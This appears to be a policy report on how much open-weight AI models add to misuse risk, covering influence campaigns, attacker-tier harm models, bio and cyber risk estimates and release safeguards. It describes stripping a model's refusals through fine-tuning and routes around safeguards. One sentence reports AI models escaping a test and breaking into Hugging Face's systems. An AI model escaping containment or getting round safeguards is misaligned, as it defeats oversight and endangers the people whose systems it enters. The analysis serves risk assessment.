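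Dark Clark's most effective fakes were audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim. ChatGPT wrote scripts for such recordings, but a small open model could write a few alarming sentences just as well, and the timing and the voice mattered more than the script.

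The clearest evidence on distribution comes from seven posts that Rybar's operator generated with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and the least popular had 57, a difference of about 2,600 times. The account that posted the most popular one had over 600,000 followers, roughly 725 times as many as the account that posted the least popular. Follower counts therefore account for most of the difference in views, and everything else, including the wording, accounts for a factor of less than four.

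CopyCop shows the same pattern. In June 2024, Recorded Future found that its new AI-written articles had received little or no attention on social media. By 2025, the stories promoted by pro-Russian influencers regularly attracted many real readers. These stories were usually deepfakes, forged dossiers and staged interviews, with the AI-written articles serving as filler around them.

Having many accounts does not ensure that posts get engagement. According to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), X's head of product has alleged that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform. Yet the Chinese law enforcement user reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. The user was reporting to superiors and had an incentive to overstate engagement,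 so the figure is probably not too low.

AI can still increase output. According to WIRED, Operation Overload made 150 videos in the 14 months to July 2024 (about 11 a month) and 367 in the nine months to May 2025 (about 41 a month). Most of the later videos used AI, but the campaign may also have gained staff or money, so the increase cannot all be attributed to AI. Volume is useful to a campaign that tries to exhaust fact-checkers, even if the public never sees the videos. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counted more than 700 emails to newsrooms and fact-checkers after September 2024, each of which takes up somebody's time.

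Views, shares and the Breakout Scale show how far a message spread, and a government denial shows that officials were worried. None of this evidence shows whether the message persuaded anyone, because a person can read a false story without believing it.

Researchers who studied the GoLaxy papers are more alarmed. Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University says people used to think that cost, scale and human labour limited propaganda, and that GoLaxy shows "those limits no longer apply" (Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025)). This is plausible for the cost of writing, but it doesn't show that GoLaxy can find an audience, and its documents leave unclear how effective its campaigns were. Its plans did go beyond mass posting to include at least 100 artificial personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English, and The Record describes personas built for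 a single target. A private conversation needs no followers, so if this approach works, distribution would matter less and model quality would matter more.

### When operators switch to open models

Bans alone give operators little reason to switch to open models. The Russian and Iranian operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs and could do so again. A ban harms them much more when it comes with a public report, because a fake think tank is useless once everyone knows who runs it. Campaigns that spent months building a front therefore have the strongest reason to keep their prompts private, while networks of throwaway accounts have almost none.

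Switching to an open model would also be easy for them. Dark Clark's operators exposed themselves mainly by having ChatGPT write reports to their boss, which a small model on a laptop could do adequately. They apparently overlooked the risk or did not take it seriously. Now that OpenAI has published how it caught them, other operators may be more careful, and the companies' reports would then leave out more of the best-run campaigns.

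Refusals give limited protection against influence operations, because most propaganda looks like ordinary political writing, which commercial models produce every day for honest users. ChatGPT did refuse to help with an openly stated plan to discredit the politician Takaichi, but the refusal did not stop the campaign. The campaign had little success, and none of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

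Some operators object to the model's opinions. Dougan complained in January 2025 that no good model existed for amplifying Russian news and said that Russia needed to train models without Western bias. Open weights allow such training, and Dougan wanted the TASS articles for it. Independence lowered the quality of CopyCop's output. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain why the model's replies kept ending up in CopyCop's published articles. A newer small model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

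Operators with good local alternatives do not always use them. The Chinese operators behind the data centre campaign used ChatGPT to attack the American AI industry, although they could have downloaded Qwen or DeepSeek. OpenAI called this ironic and said it could not tell why they did it (PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*). Convenience is the most likely explanation, as it was for many criminals.

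A new open-weight release therefore adds little to most influence campaigns. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 was good enough for CopyCop, anyone can still download it, and a better model would not bring the network more readers. The gain is larger for campaigns in languages that small models handle badly, and for those that need convincing voices or long private conversations.

The advantage of open models could grow if AI agents begin to handle distribution. The operators of the data centre campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). An agent that could run a believable account for a year and slowly win real followers would remove part of what has limited these campaigns, and a self-hosted agent could do this without being monitored by a model provider. Social media companies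 would still monitor the accounts, though. By the operators' own count, platforms removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days of the campaign against Takaichi, and using a private model would not have prevented those removals.

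## Does the risk come from many weak attackers or a few strong ones?

The total extra harm from an open-weight release depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try, how much the release improves their chances, and how much damage they do when they succeed. The attackers who gain most will not necessarily do most of that harm, because a novice may gain much less than a criminal team but there are far more novices.

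### Adding up the harm

For each capability tier, the expected extra harm in a year is:

Added harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × added chance of success × harm per success

Tse and colleagues point out that a single release reaches every tier of attacker at once, so the total risk is the sum over all tiers. The table uses invented numbers for two tiers.

| | Weak individuals | Strong groups |
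|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100,000 | 20 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Added chance of success | 0.5% | 5% |
| Harm per success | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Added successes per year | 50 | 0.5 |
| Added harm per year | $1 million | $5 million |

The strong groups add five times as much harm, although they succeed only once every two years. If each weak attempt also had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 billion of harm, for example by starting an epidemic, the 10,000 weak attempts a year would add another $1 billion of expected harm, 200 times what the strong groups add. Such a disaster would happen about once a century, so in a typical year the weak attackers would still add only about $1 million, and anyone who judged by experience would conclude that the strong groups mattered more.

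This reversal depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure. At one in a billion, it would add only $1 million and the strong groups would stay ahead. The two tiers are equal at four in a billion. Strong groups might also cause a disaster, and if each of their attempts had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, they would add $1 billion too.

A release can change the other terms as well as the chance of success. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, expects people with basic technical knowledge to carry out attacks they previously couldn't, which raises their chance of success. Criminal syndicates could run larger and faster operations with lower overheads, which mainly raises the number of attempts. When several terms change, the analyst has to calculate the expected harm with and without the release and take the difference.

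### Why averages mislead

Harm is heavy-tailed when a few very large events account for much of the total. Terrorism is a well-studied example. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers attacks worldwide between 1968 and June 2006. The 9,101 fatal attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each. The deadliest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all deaths in the data.

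For attacks with at least 12 deaths, the researchers found that frequency follows a power law:

P(x) ∝ x^(−α), with α = 2.38

P(x) is how often attacks kill x people. With this exponent, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 24 times as common as attacks that kill at least 1,000. A bell curve would make the larger attacks practically impossible. If human height followed a power law with roughly the same average as now, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. The fitted curve implies that the 6% of deadly attacks that killed 12 or more people caused roughly 60% of the deaths.

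The exponent determines how far an average can be trusted. At 2.38, a tenfold increase in size makes attacks 24 times rarer, so the very largest attacks contribute less to the total than large ones do. When the exponent is below 2, the largest attacks dominate the total. For the 19 chemical and biological attacks in the data, Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 1.5 for deaths and injuries combined. A tenfold increase in size then makes attacks only about three times rarer, so each step up in size adds more casualties than the one before. The sarin attack in Tokyo accounts for about 96% of the casualties in this group. Nineteen attacks are too few for a precise exponent, and the researchers note that the recorded casualty figure for Tokyo is too high. Still, an average calculated before that attack would have been far too low.

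An analyst therefore can't estimate the harm per successful attack from past cases that happen not to include a disaster. Expert judgement is also weakest on this question. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how wars between smaller powers could add to catastrophic terrorism, says AI-assisted planning is likely to increase the number of attacks and their success rate. It rates an increase in severity as only a "realistic possibility", although severity could affect the total harm more than either.

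### The case for many weak attackers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it. But he argues that any person has some small chance of wanting to, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough population will include some who do. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

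The danger depends on how many of the people willing to use such a weapon could make one. Suppose one person in 10 million is willing. If 1,000 people could make the weapon, there is a one-in-10,000 chance that at least one of them would use it. If 100 million people could make it, about ten of them would use it.

A weapon that is hard to make can still be a serious risk if it is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, and thinks most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions in a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years without far stronger policing. So an open-weight model could be dangerous even if very few people managed to use it for mass harm.

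Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because it is technically difficult, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. If so, the small number of past attacks is weak evidence of what would happen once the technical obstacles were gone.

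One objection is that a model helps with only part of what an attack requires. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats a biological attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If the physical stages remain difficult, the overall chance may stay low even when AI greatly improves the chances at the stages that depend on information. Suppose an attack has two information stages and two physical stages. If AI raises the chance of success at each information stage from 20% to 80%, while each physical stage stays at 5%, the overall chance rises from one in 10,000 to one in 625.

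The objection is correct that almost every attempt would still fail. But the chance of success is now 16 times as high, and if the number of attempts stays the same, so is the expected harm. Physical obstacles are therefore less reassuring about a large population of attackers than about any one of them.

After a first serious attack, governments would probably restrict materials and watch buyers more closely, whereas Bostrom's argument assumes that they do not greatly improve their ability to stop individuals. These measures would help against attacks that kill hundreds or thousands of people, but they would come too late for a pathogen that spread worldwide from the first release. Bostrom also points out that the first attack could inspire imitators.

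### The case for a few strong attackers

A difficult attack favours skilled people even when they are heavily outnumbered. *Who Should We Fear More*, a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson, models a biological attack as a series of steps. It assumes that there are many weak actors and few powerful ones, and that power improves the chance of success at every step. In this model, a powerful actor would probably be responsible if an attack happened. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

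A simplified version shows why. Suppose a million weak attackers each have a 10% chance of completing any given step, a hundred strong attackers each have an 80% chance, and everyone tries once.

| Steps in the attack | Successes by weak attackers | Successes by strong attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 | 33 |
| 4 | 100 | 41 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 51 |

With seven steps, the strong attackers succeed about 200 times as often as the weak ones. If AI did three of the steps for everyone, the weak attackers as a group would have more successes than the strong ones.

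*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to ESM3, an AI model for biology, and judges that it could make four of the seven steps in the standard chain easier. This judgement is subjective, and making a step easier does not remove it. A single hard step can also restore the strong attackers' lead. If one of the four remaining steps in the example stayed as hard as before, and weak attackers completed it only once in a thousand tries, they would succeed once in total, while strong attackers would succeed 41 times.

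History also suggests that large harms usually need organisation. The person behind the 2001 anthrax letters had expert knowledge and very sophisticated laboratory equipment, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The letters killed five people and infected 17 others. A group can buy equipment, replace a member who is arrested and keep trying after a failure.

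*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) also attributes the worst attacks to a few large cells. It explains the power law in terrorism by assuming that cells merge and break up until a few are very large, and that an attack's severity depends on the size of the cell behind it. But Clauset and colleagues had earlier proposed that the power law arises because governments stop most large plots before they happen. Both explanations fit the observed pattern, so the pattern can't establish that a cell's size determines how deadly its attacks are.

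*Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes to Holden Karnofsky the argument that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. An organisation can combine skill and intent by recruiting experts. Karnofsky's point is that AI could also combine them, by giving the necessary skills to people who already have the intent. The shortage of people with both explains why there have been few attacks so far, and is a reason to expect more if models become good enough at teaching these skills.

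Strong attackers are also easier to deter. A state that released a contagious virus might infect its own population, and a ransomware gang can't collect payments from a collapsed economy. But Bostrom warns that powerful actors may cause enormous harm when they have an incentive to, for example if they believe striking first is the only way to survive a war.

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson argue that AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states and terrorist groups, according to almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

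### Models that count the attackers

Few risk models specify how many attackers they assume. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* includes the number of attacks in its formula for biology but assigns it no value. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does give figures for how many individuals and groups of up to five try to start an epidemic.

Righetti compares a baseline with a hypothetical future in which AI coaches people through laboratory work and planning. The table shows the central estimates for three groups of people. The last row is the product of these estimates, before allowing for attackers who get caught or whose plans fail.

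| | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same share with AI coaching | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, per million able, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same rate with AI coaching | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
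| Attempts per 1,000 years, baseline | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Attempts per 1,000 years with AI coaching | 18 | 132 | 40 |

In the baseline, biology PhDs make just over half of the attempts, despite being less than 0.1% of the modeled population. With AI coaching, their share of attempts falls to 9%, and science and engineering graduates account for most of the rest. Sandberg and Nelson predict the same shift from few attackers to many when an attack gets easier.

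Righetti estimates that AI coaching would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused this way from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 14,000 figure runs from about 1,000 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five professional-standard forecasters gave similar but somewhat lower estimates. Their median was 8,000 deaths a year with AI coaching.

These estimates apply only if AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them produce satisfactory attack plans. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks. Righetti also leaves out larger groups and states, so the model can't show whether they would add more harm than individuals. Some groups can match a state's spending. Aum Shinrikyo spent about as much on its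 weapons as South Africa and Iraq spent on their biological weapons programmes, an estimated $30 million and $80 million respectively.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. One scenario covers ten ransomware gangs with about ten members each. Without AI, each gang attacks 200 small or medium-sized companies a year, and 6.4% of the attacks succeed technically. That makes 128 successful attacks a year across the ten gangs. Each costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million in harm.

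With the AI available in October 2025, the 90% range for the same scenario is $9 million to $1.75 billion. The researchers used the method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), in which experts estimate a range for each factor and a computer samples from those ranges many times to produce a range for the total. Here, the estimates came from a language model instead of experts. Nine human experts who estimated the same scenario expected a much larger increase in harm.

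Across the nine scenarios, AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. Espionage by the most capable states fell, which the researchers attribute partly to how the language model expressed its uncertainty. Proportional increases do not show which attackers add the most harm, because doubling a harm of $1 million adds $1 million, while a 1% increase in a harm of $1 billion adds $10 million.

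All these figures are estimates of the effect of AI as a whole, and an open-weight release accounts for only part of it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which presents an earlier model of hacking risk, separates the chance that an attacker gets access to an AI model's capabilities from the chance of succeeding with them. Publishing the weights mainly raises the chance of access. If half of Righetti's would-be attackers could already get the same coaching from a closed model, a release would add roughly 6,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000.

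### Four kinds of harm

Fraud best fits the picture of many weak attackers. Each victim's loss is limited, so total harm grows mainly with the number of attempts, and one scam is very unlikely to cause a disaster. Amateurs can still steal a lot. The hacking study cites a man who impersonated a construction company worker and redirected $470,000 of invoice payments, and a California couple who took $2.8 million by changing the details on an invoice. An open-weight release adds little to the total harm from fraud, because commercial chatbots already do most of what fraudsters need.

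In disruptive hacking, groups with moderate resources probably cause most of the harm for now. The same study assumes there are about 700 ransomware gangs, 200 with ten members and 500 with one or two, so most of the people involved belong to the larger gangs. But an attacker can do a lot of damage without large ambitions, because about four-fifths of the cost in the ransomware scenario is the victim's recovery and one-fifth is the ransom. As AI agents take over more of the work, unskilled attackers' share of this harm should rise.

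A few strong attackers, however, dominate the risk from attacks on infrastructure. In one of the study's scenarios, a state's hackers cut off power to about a million customers of a large American electricity company. To do this, they must move through several separate networks and trigger the failures together. This risk has a heavier tail than that of ordinary ransomware because hospitals, telephones and factories all depend on electricity.

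Espionage also comes mainly from a few strong attackers. Stolen missile designs, for example, are worth most to a government that can build missiles or defend against them. Weaker attackers contribute by stealing passwords and selling access to networks, so an open model that helps them could indirectly help a state. The most capable states gain little directly from an open model, but sanctioned states with fewer alternatives may gain more.

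Mass-casualty attacks are the hardest to judge because the answer depends on the weapon. With guns and explosives, what the attacker can obtain and carry limits the number of deaths, and most of these attackers would gain mainly privacy from an open model. A contagious virus can spread just as far whether one person or a government releases it, so the total risk depends almost entirely on how many attackers can complete every step of an attack.

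Small organised groups are probably the greater danger while laboratory work remains hard, because they have the intent and some ability to overcome practical problems. Lone attackers could become the greater danger if that work became easy. Trials in which novices do laboratory work would therefore give better warning of this change than tests of how well a model answers biology questions.

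## How assumptions about attackers change a release decision

A developer's decision whether to publish a model's weights can depend on which attacker it imitates in testing. Developers rarely have the figures to add up the expected harm from every group of attackers, so they imitate one attacker, test what that attacker could do with the model, and compare the result with a threshold or with models that attackers already have.

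### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not have trained a similar model from scratch.

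Computing costs alone would not have prevented that. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. On RAND's scale, that amount falls between the budgets of a crime syndicate (OC3) and a standard operation by a leading state (OC4). The attacker would mainly have lacked expertise and the money for experiments before the final run.

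The team first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. The team then trained one version for biology, which practised searching the web and finding errors in laboratory instructions, and another for hacking, which practised on 264 security puzzles.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Its closed model o3 was below that level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the others. It generally scored higher than three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but on most tests at least one of them scored nearly as well. Extra training on hacking barely improved its results. No model completed an attack on any of the five simulated networks without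 hints.

OpenAI said it released gpt-oss because even a well-resourced attacker could not bring the model up to the High level, and because the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might advance them slightly.

The second reason depended partly on timing. The outside testers at SecureBio had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model and found gpt-oss roughly 3 to 5 points ahead. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, which made the release look safer although gpt-oss had not changed. However, OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already do.

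### A weaker or a stronger attacker

One test consisted of long questions about creating biological threats. The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of 20%. A developer that considered only attackers who cannot modify a model would have concluded that gpt-oss was harmless.

OpenAI's threshold is about novices, but its simulated attacker was highly skilled. This makes sense for an open model, because novices can download a version that a skilled team has modified. However, OpenAI measured how well the model answered questions, and the 2025 laboratory trial suggests that this is different from how much novices could achieve with it.

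It also matters how many attempts an attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level security puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded team searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts on its own machines. An intruder in a live network would probably set off an alarm long before then.

An attacker stronger than the simulated one might raise gpt-oss's scores by training it on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, or by building better software around it. But a state that could train a better model itself would gain little from the release, even if gpt-oss scored highly. Assuming a stronger attacker therefore raises the estimate of what the model can do, but beyond some point it lowers the estimate of how much the release helps that attacker.

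The choice of comparison model also depends on the attacker. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the help someone could get by jailbreaking the public version or splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. For an attacker who cannot do either, or cannot risk being seen, o3 is not a real alternative, so the best existing open model is a fairer comparison.

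Newer models have overtaken every model in the study. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. OpenAI's method is still useful, but its finding that gpt-oss fell short of the High level is not evidence that today's best open models also fall short.

### Lower thresholds for open models

The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI considers four dimensions together:

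- The deployment environment is where people use the model and who can oversee them.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including attackers, careless users and the model itself.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do after a well-resourced attacker has modified it.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good cyber defences or checks on orders for DNA.

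A release crosses the threshold when the first three create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a poorly prepared one.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should reach the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the provider of a closed model can stop some misuse. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse each model, and 40% are stopped with the closed model but only 10% with the open one. The total harm would be equal only if the 900 remaining attempts with the open model each did, on average, a third less harm than the 600 with the closed one.

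The size of this adjustment depends on the attackers. If all 1,000 were skilled enough to get past the closed model's safeguards 90% of the time, the two thresholds would be the same. The framework does not quantify how much lower the threshold for open models should be.

Developers then place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, other parts of society have to deal with the consequences.

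The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. The vetted security partners got a head start by testing it first, but Z.AI could not control what happened after it published the weights, and anyone can now rent an uncensored copy.

Developers assign a model to a zone by overall judgement instead of a fixed score, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones if one pictured the attacker as a lone amateur and the other as a professional team that shares its work.

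### Which attackers each measure stops

Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers before publishing it. The model had become better at exploiting software flaws during training, partly from security material in the general data and partly from security exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an attack that could run any code. A version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3%. Filtering the training data therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

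A rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. The released version of K3.1 Pro does not beat that score, though the unfiltered version would have. An attacker who can run either model can choose DeepSeek's.

The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19% after filtering. This probably hinders novices most, because they cannot repair an attack that almost works. A skilled hacker could complete the attack by hand or make more than three attempts. A well-resourced team could also train the missing skills back in, although that takes a lot of hardware for a model of this size.

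The effect was limited partly because hacking draws heavily on general skills. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the model often failed because it managed its time badly or gave up too soon. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap between K3 and the best closed models more to reliability over long operations than to security knowledge. Removing training on hacking does not remove these general abilities, which developers are trying to improve for ordinary customers.

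Filtering may work better for specialised facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched after training. But the filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability.

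Moonshot also delayed the weights. It offered K3.1 Pro through its app and API on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights within 12 days, by 4 November. Any customer could use the model in the meantime, so the delay mainly affected people who wanted a private or modified copy. Vetted access, as with GLM-5.3, keeps out far more attackers. The table compares these measures with two others.

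| Measure | Whom it hinders most | Who can get around it | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Impulsive users | Anyone who finds an uncensored copy | When someone publishes such a copy |
| Filtering the training data | Novices and small teams | Well-resourced teams, and anyone with an equally good open model | When someone retrains the model or a rival publishes a better one |
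| Offering only hosted access at first | Attackers who need privacy or a modified copy | Criminals with innocent-looking requests | When the developer publishes the weights |
| Admitting only vetted partners at first | Almost all attackers | Thieves and spies who break into a partner's systems | When the developer widens access |
| Never publishing the weights | Attackers who need privacy or a modified copy | People with jailbreaks or stolen accounts, and states that can steal the weights | When a rival publishes an equally good model |

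### What defenders gain

Open models can also help the people attackers target, particularly those who cannot get the same help from closed ones. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines.

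Governments can cut off access too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 18 days. A foreign company that relied on either for its security would have needed another model at short notice.

But finding flaws helps defenders only if somebody can fix them, and an attacker with a similar model needs only one that nobody has fixed. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a closed model, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, it had confirmed 1,587 serious flaws and reported about 530 of them to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers had fixed 75, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

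Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, so the maintainers had fixed those 75 flaws in about six weeks. In July the UK AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. At their early pace, the maintainers would fix only about 200 to 400 of the 1,587 flaws in that time. They might speed up as more reports arrived, but defenders would still have a lot of work left when attackers got an open model of similar ability.

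The 12 days that Moonshot planned were even less adequate. The median time to completely fix a flaw that attackers are known to be using has risen from 32 to 43 days, while attackers on average start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw within a day. Early access therefore helps most when it lasts for months and goes to organisations that can write the fixes and get them installed.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models let more organisations secure their own software, including neglected older systems. This benefits a company with its own programmers. A small hospital that has to wait for a supplier's update gains much less, and it may face better-equipped attackers in the meantime. Filtering out security material probably also makes the model worse at helping defenders, since they need many of the same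 skills as attackers to find a flaw.

Open weights help defenders less in biology than in software security. Companies can screen DNA orders whether or not the latest model's weights are public, and no software update can protect people from a new virus. Defenders' gains are therefore a stronger argument for publishing a model that is good at programming than for publishing one that is unusually good at virology.

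### Small additions and a growing total

Comparing each new model with the best existing one can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose every developer agrees to publish only models that score no more than 5 points above the best open model on a hacking test. Ten releases in a row could raise the best score from 30 to 80 without anyone breaking the rule.

Moonshot's figures show the same problem. K3.1 Pro more than doubled the score of K3, which was only three months older, but it did not improve on the best open score, which V4.1-Flash had already reached. An attacker who already uses V4.1-Flash gains nothing on this test from K3.1 Pro, but attackers as a group gained a great deal from the two releases together.

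Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A rule of releasing only open models that trail public closed ones limits how quickly open models improve, but not how capable they eventually become, because the limit rises with every new closed model. The rule also rests on the assumption that attackers can already use closed models, which is less true of attackers who cannot get past the safeguards.

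Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This could cause the same problem, since a model well below the frontier of 2028 may be more dangerous than any model today. They partly address this by setting red lines for unacceptable outcomes and asking developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Wallace and colleagues also advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

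A fixed limit on capability would prevent this if every leading developer kept to it. Once one publishes a model above the limit, the others reduce the risk much less by holding back, because attackers can already use that model. The first release above a dangerous level is therefore the most important to get right, even if the model is only slightly more capable than the one before it.

### Scores without a stated attacker

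A hacking score of 81% is hard to interpret without knowing which attacker the test represents. Moonshot's test gives the model the source code and a hint, so it best fits someone who already knows roughly where the flaw is, such as a criminal who reads about a newly disclosed flaw and wants to use it before companies install the fix. The test tells us less about a spy looking for an undiscovered flaw, or a novice who would not know what to do after breaking in.

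If nobody specifies the attacker before testing, a developer can also choose the most convenient one after seeing the results. It could dismiss a high score because amateurs cannot run such a large model, or take reassurance from a low score in a novice trial even if experts were the real concern. Writing the attacker profile before testing, as Zhang proposes, would make this harder.

As outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang sent OpenAI 22 recommendations on its gpt-oss tests, and OpenAI acted on 11. One change was to state more clearly what it assumed about attackers with few resources, including their computing power, skill and data. Readers who disagree with those assumptions can at least work out how the conclusion would change.

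Even a well-specified test can't prove that a model is safe, because a real attacker might find a better method than the simulated one. A test can only show that one kind of attacker succeeded. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Government policy since 2024

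In July 2024 the NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act. The best open models then were far weaker than today's, so its judgement of the risk is now mainly of historical interest.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a system in which companies can share certain frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before release, according to Aspen Digital. This could give officials time to test a model against several kinds of attacker, but companies can decline to take part.

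A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow them down or switch them off. Developers could not do this once other people had downloaded the weights, so the bill could effectively rule out open releases of the models it covers. The administration was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. A ban would mainly affect law-abiding American companies, including those that use the models for defence, while criminals and foreign states could keep downloading them.

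In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. If the final rules covered general-purpose models with these abilities, they could affect sanctioned states more than any American measure, because those states depend heavily on the weights that Chinese companies publish.
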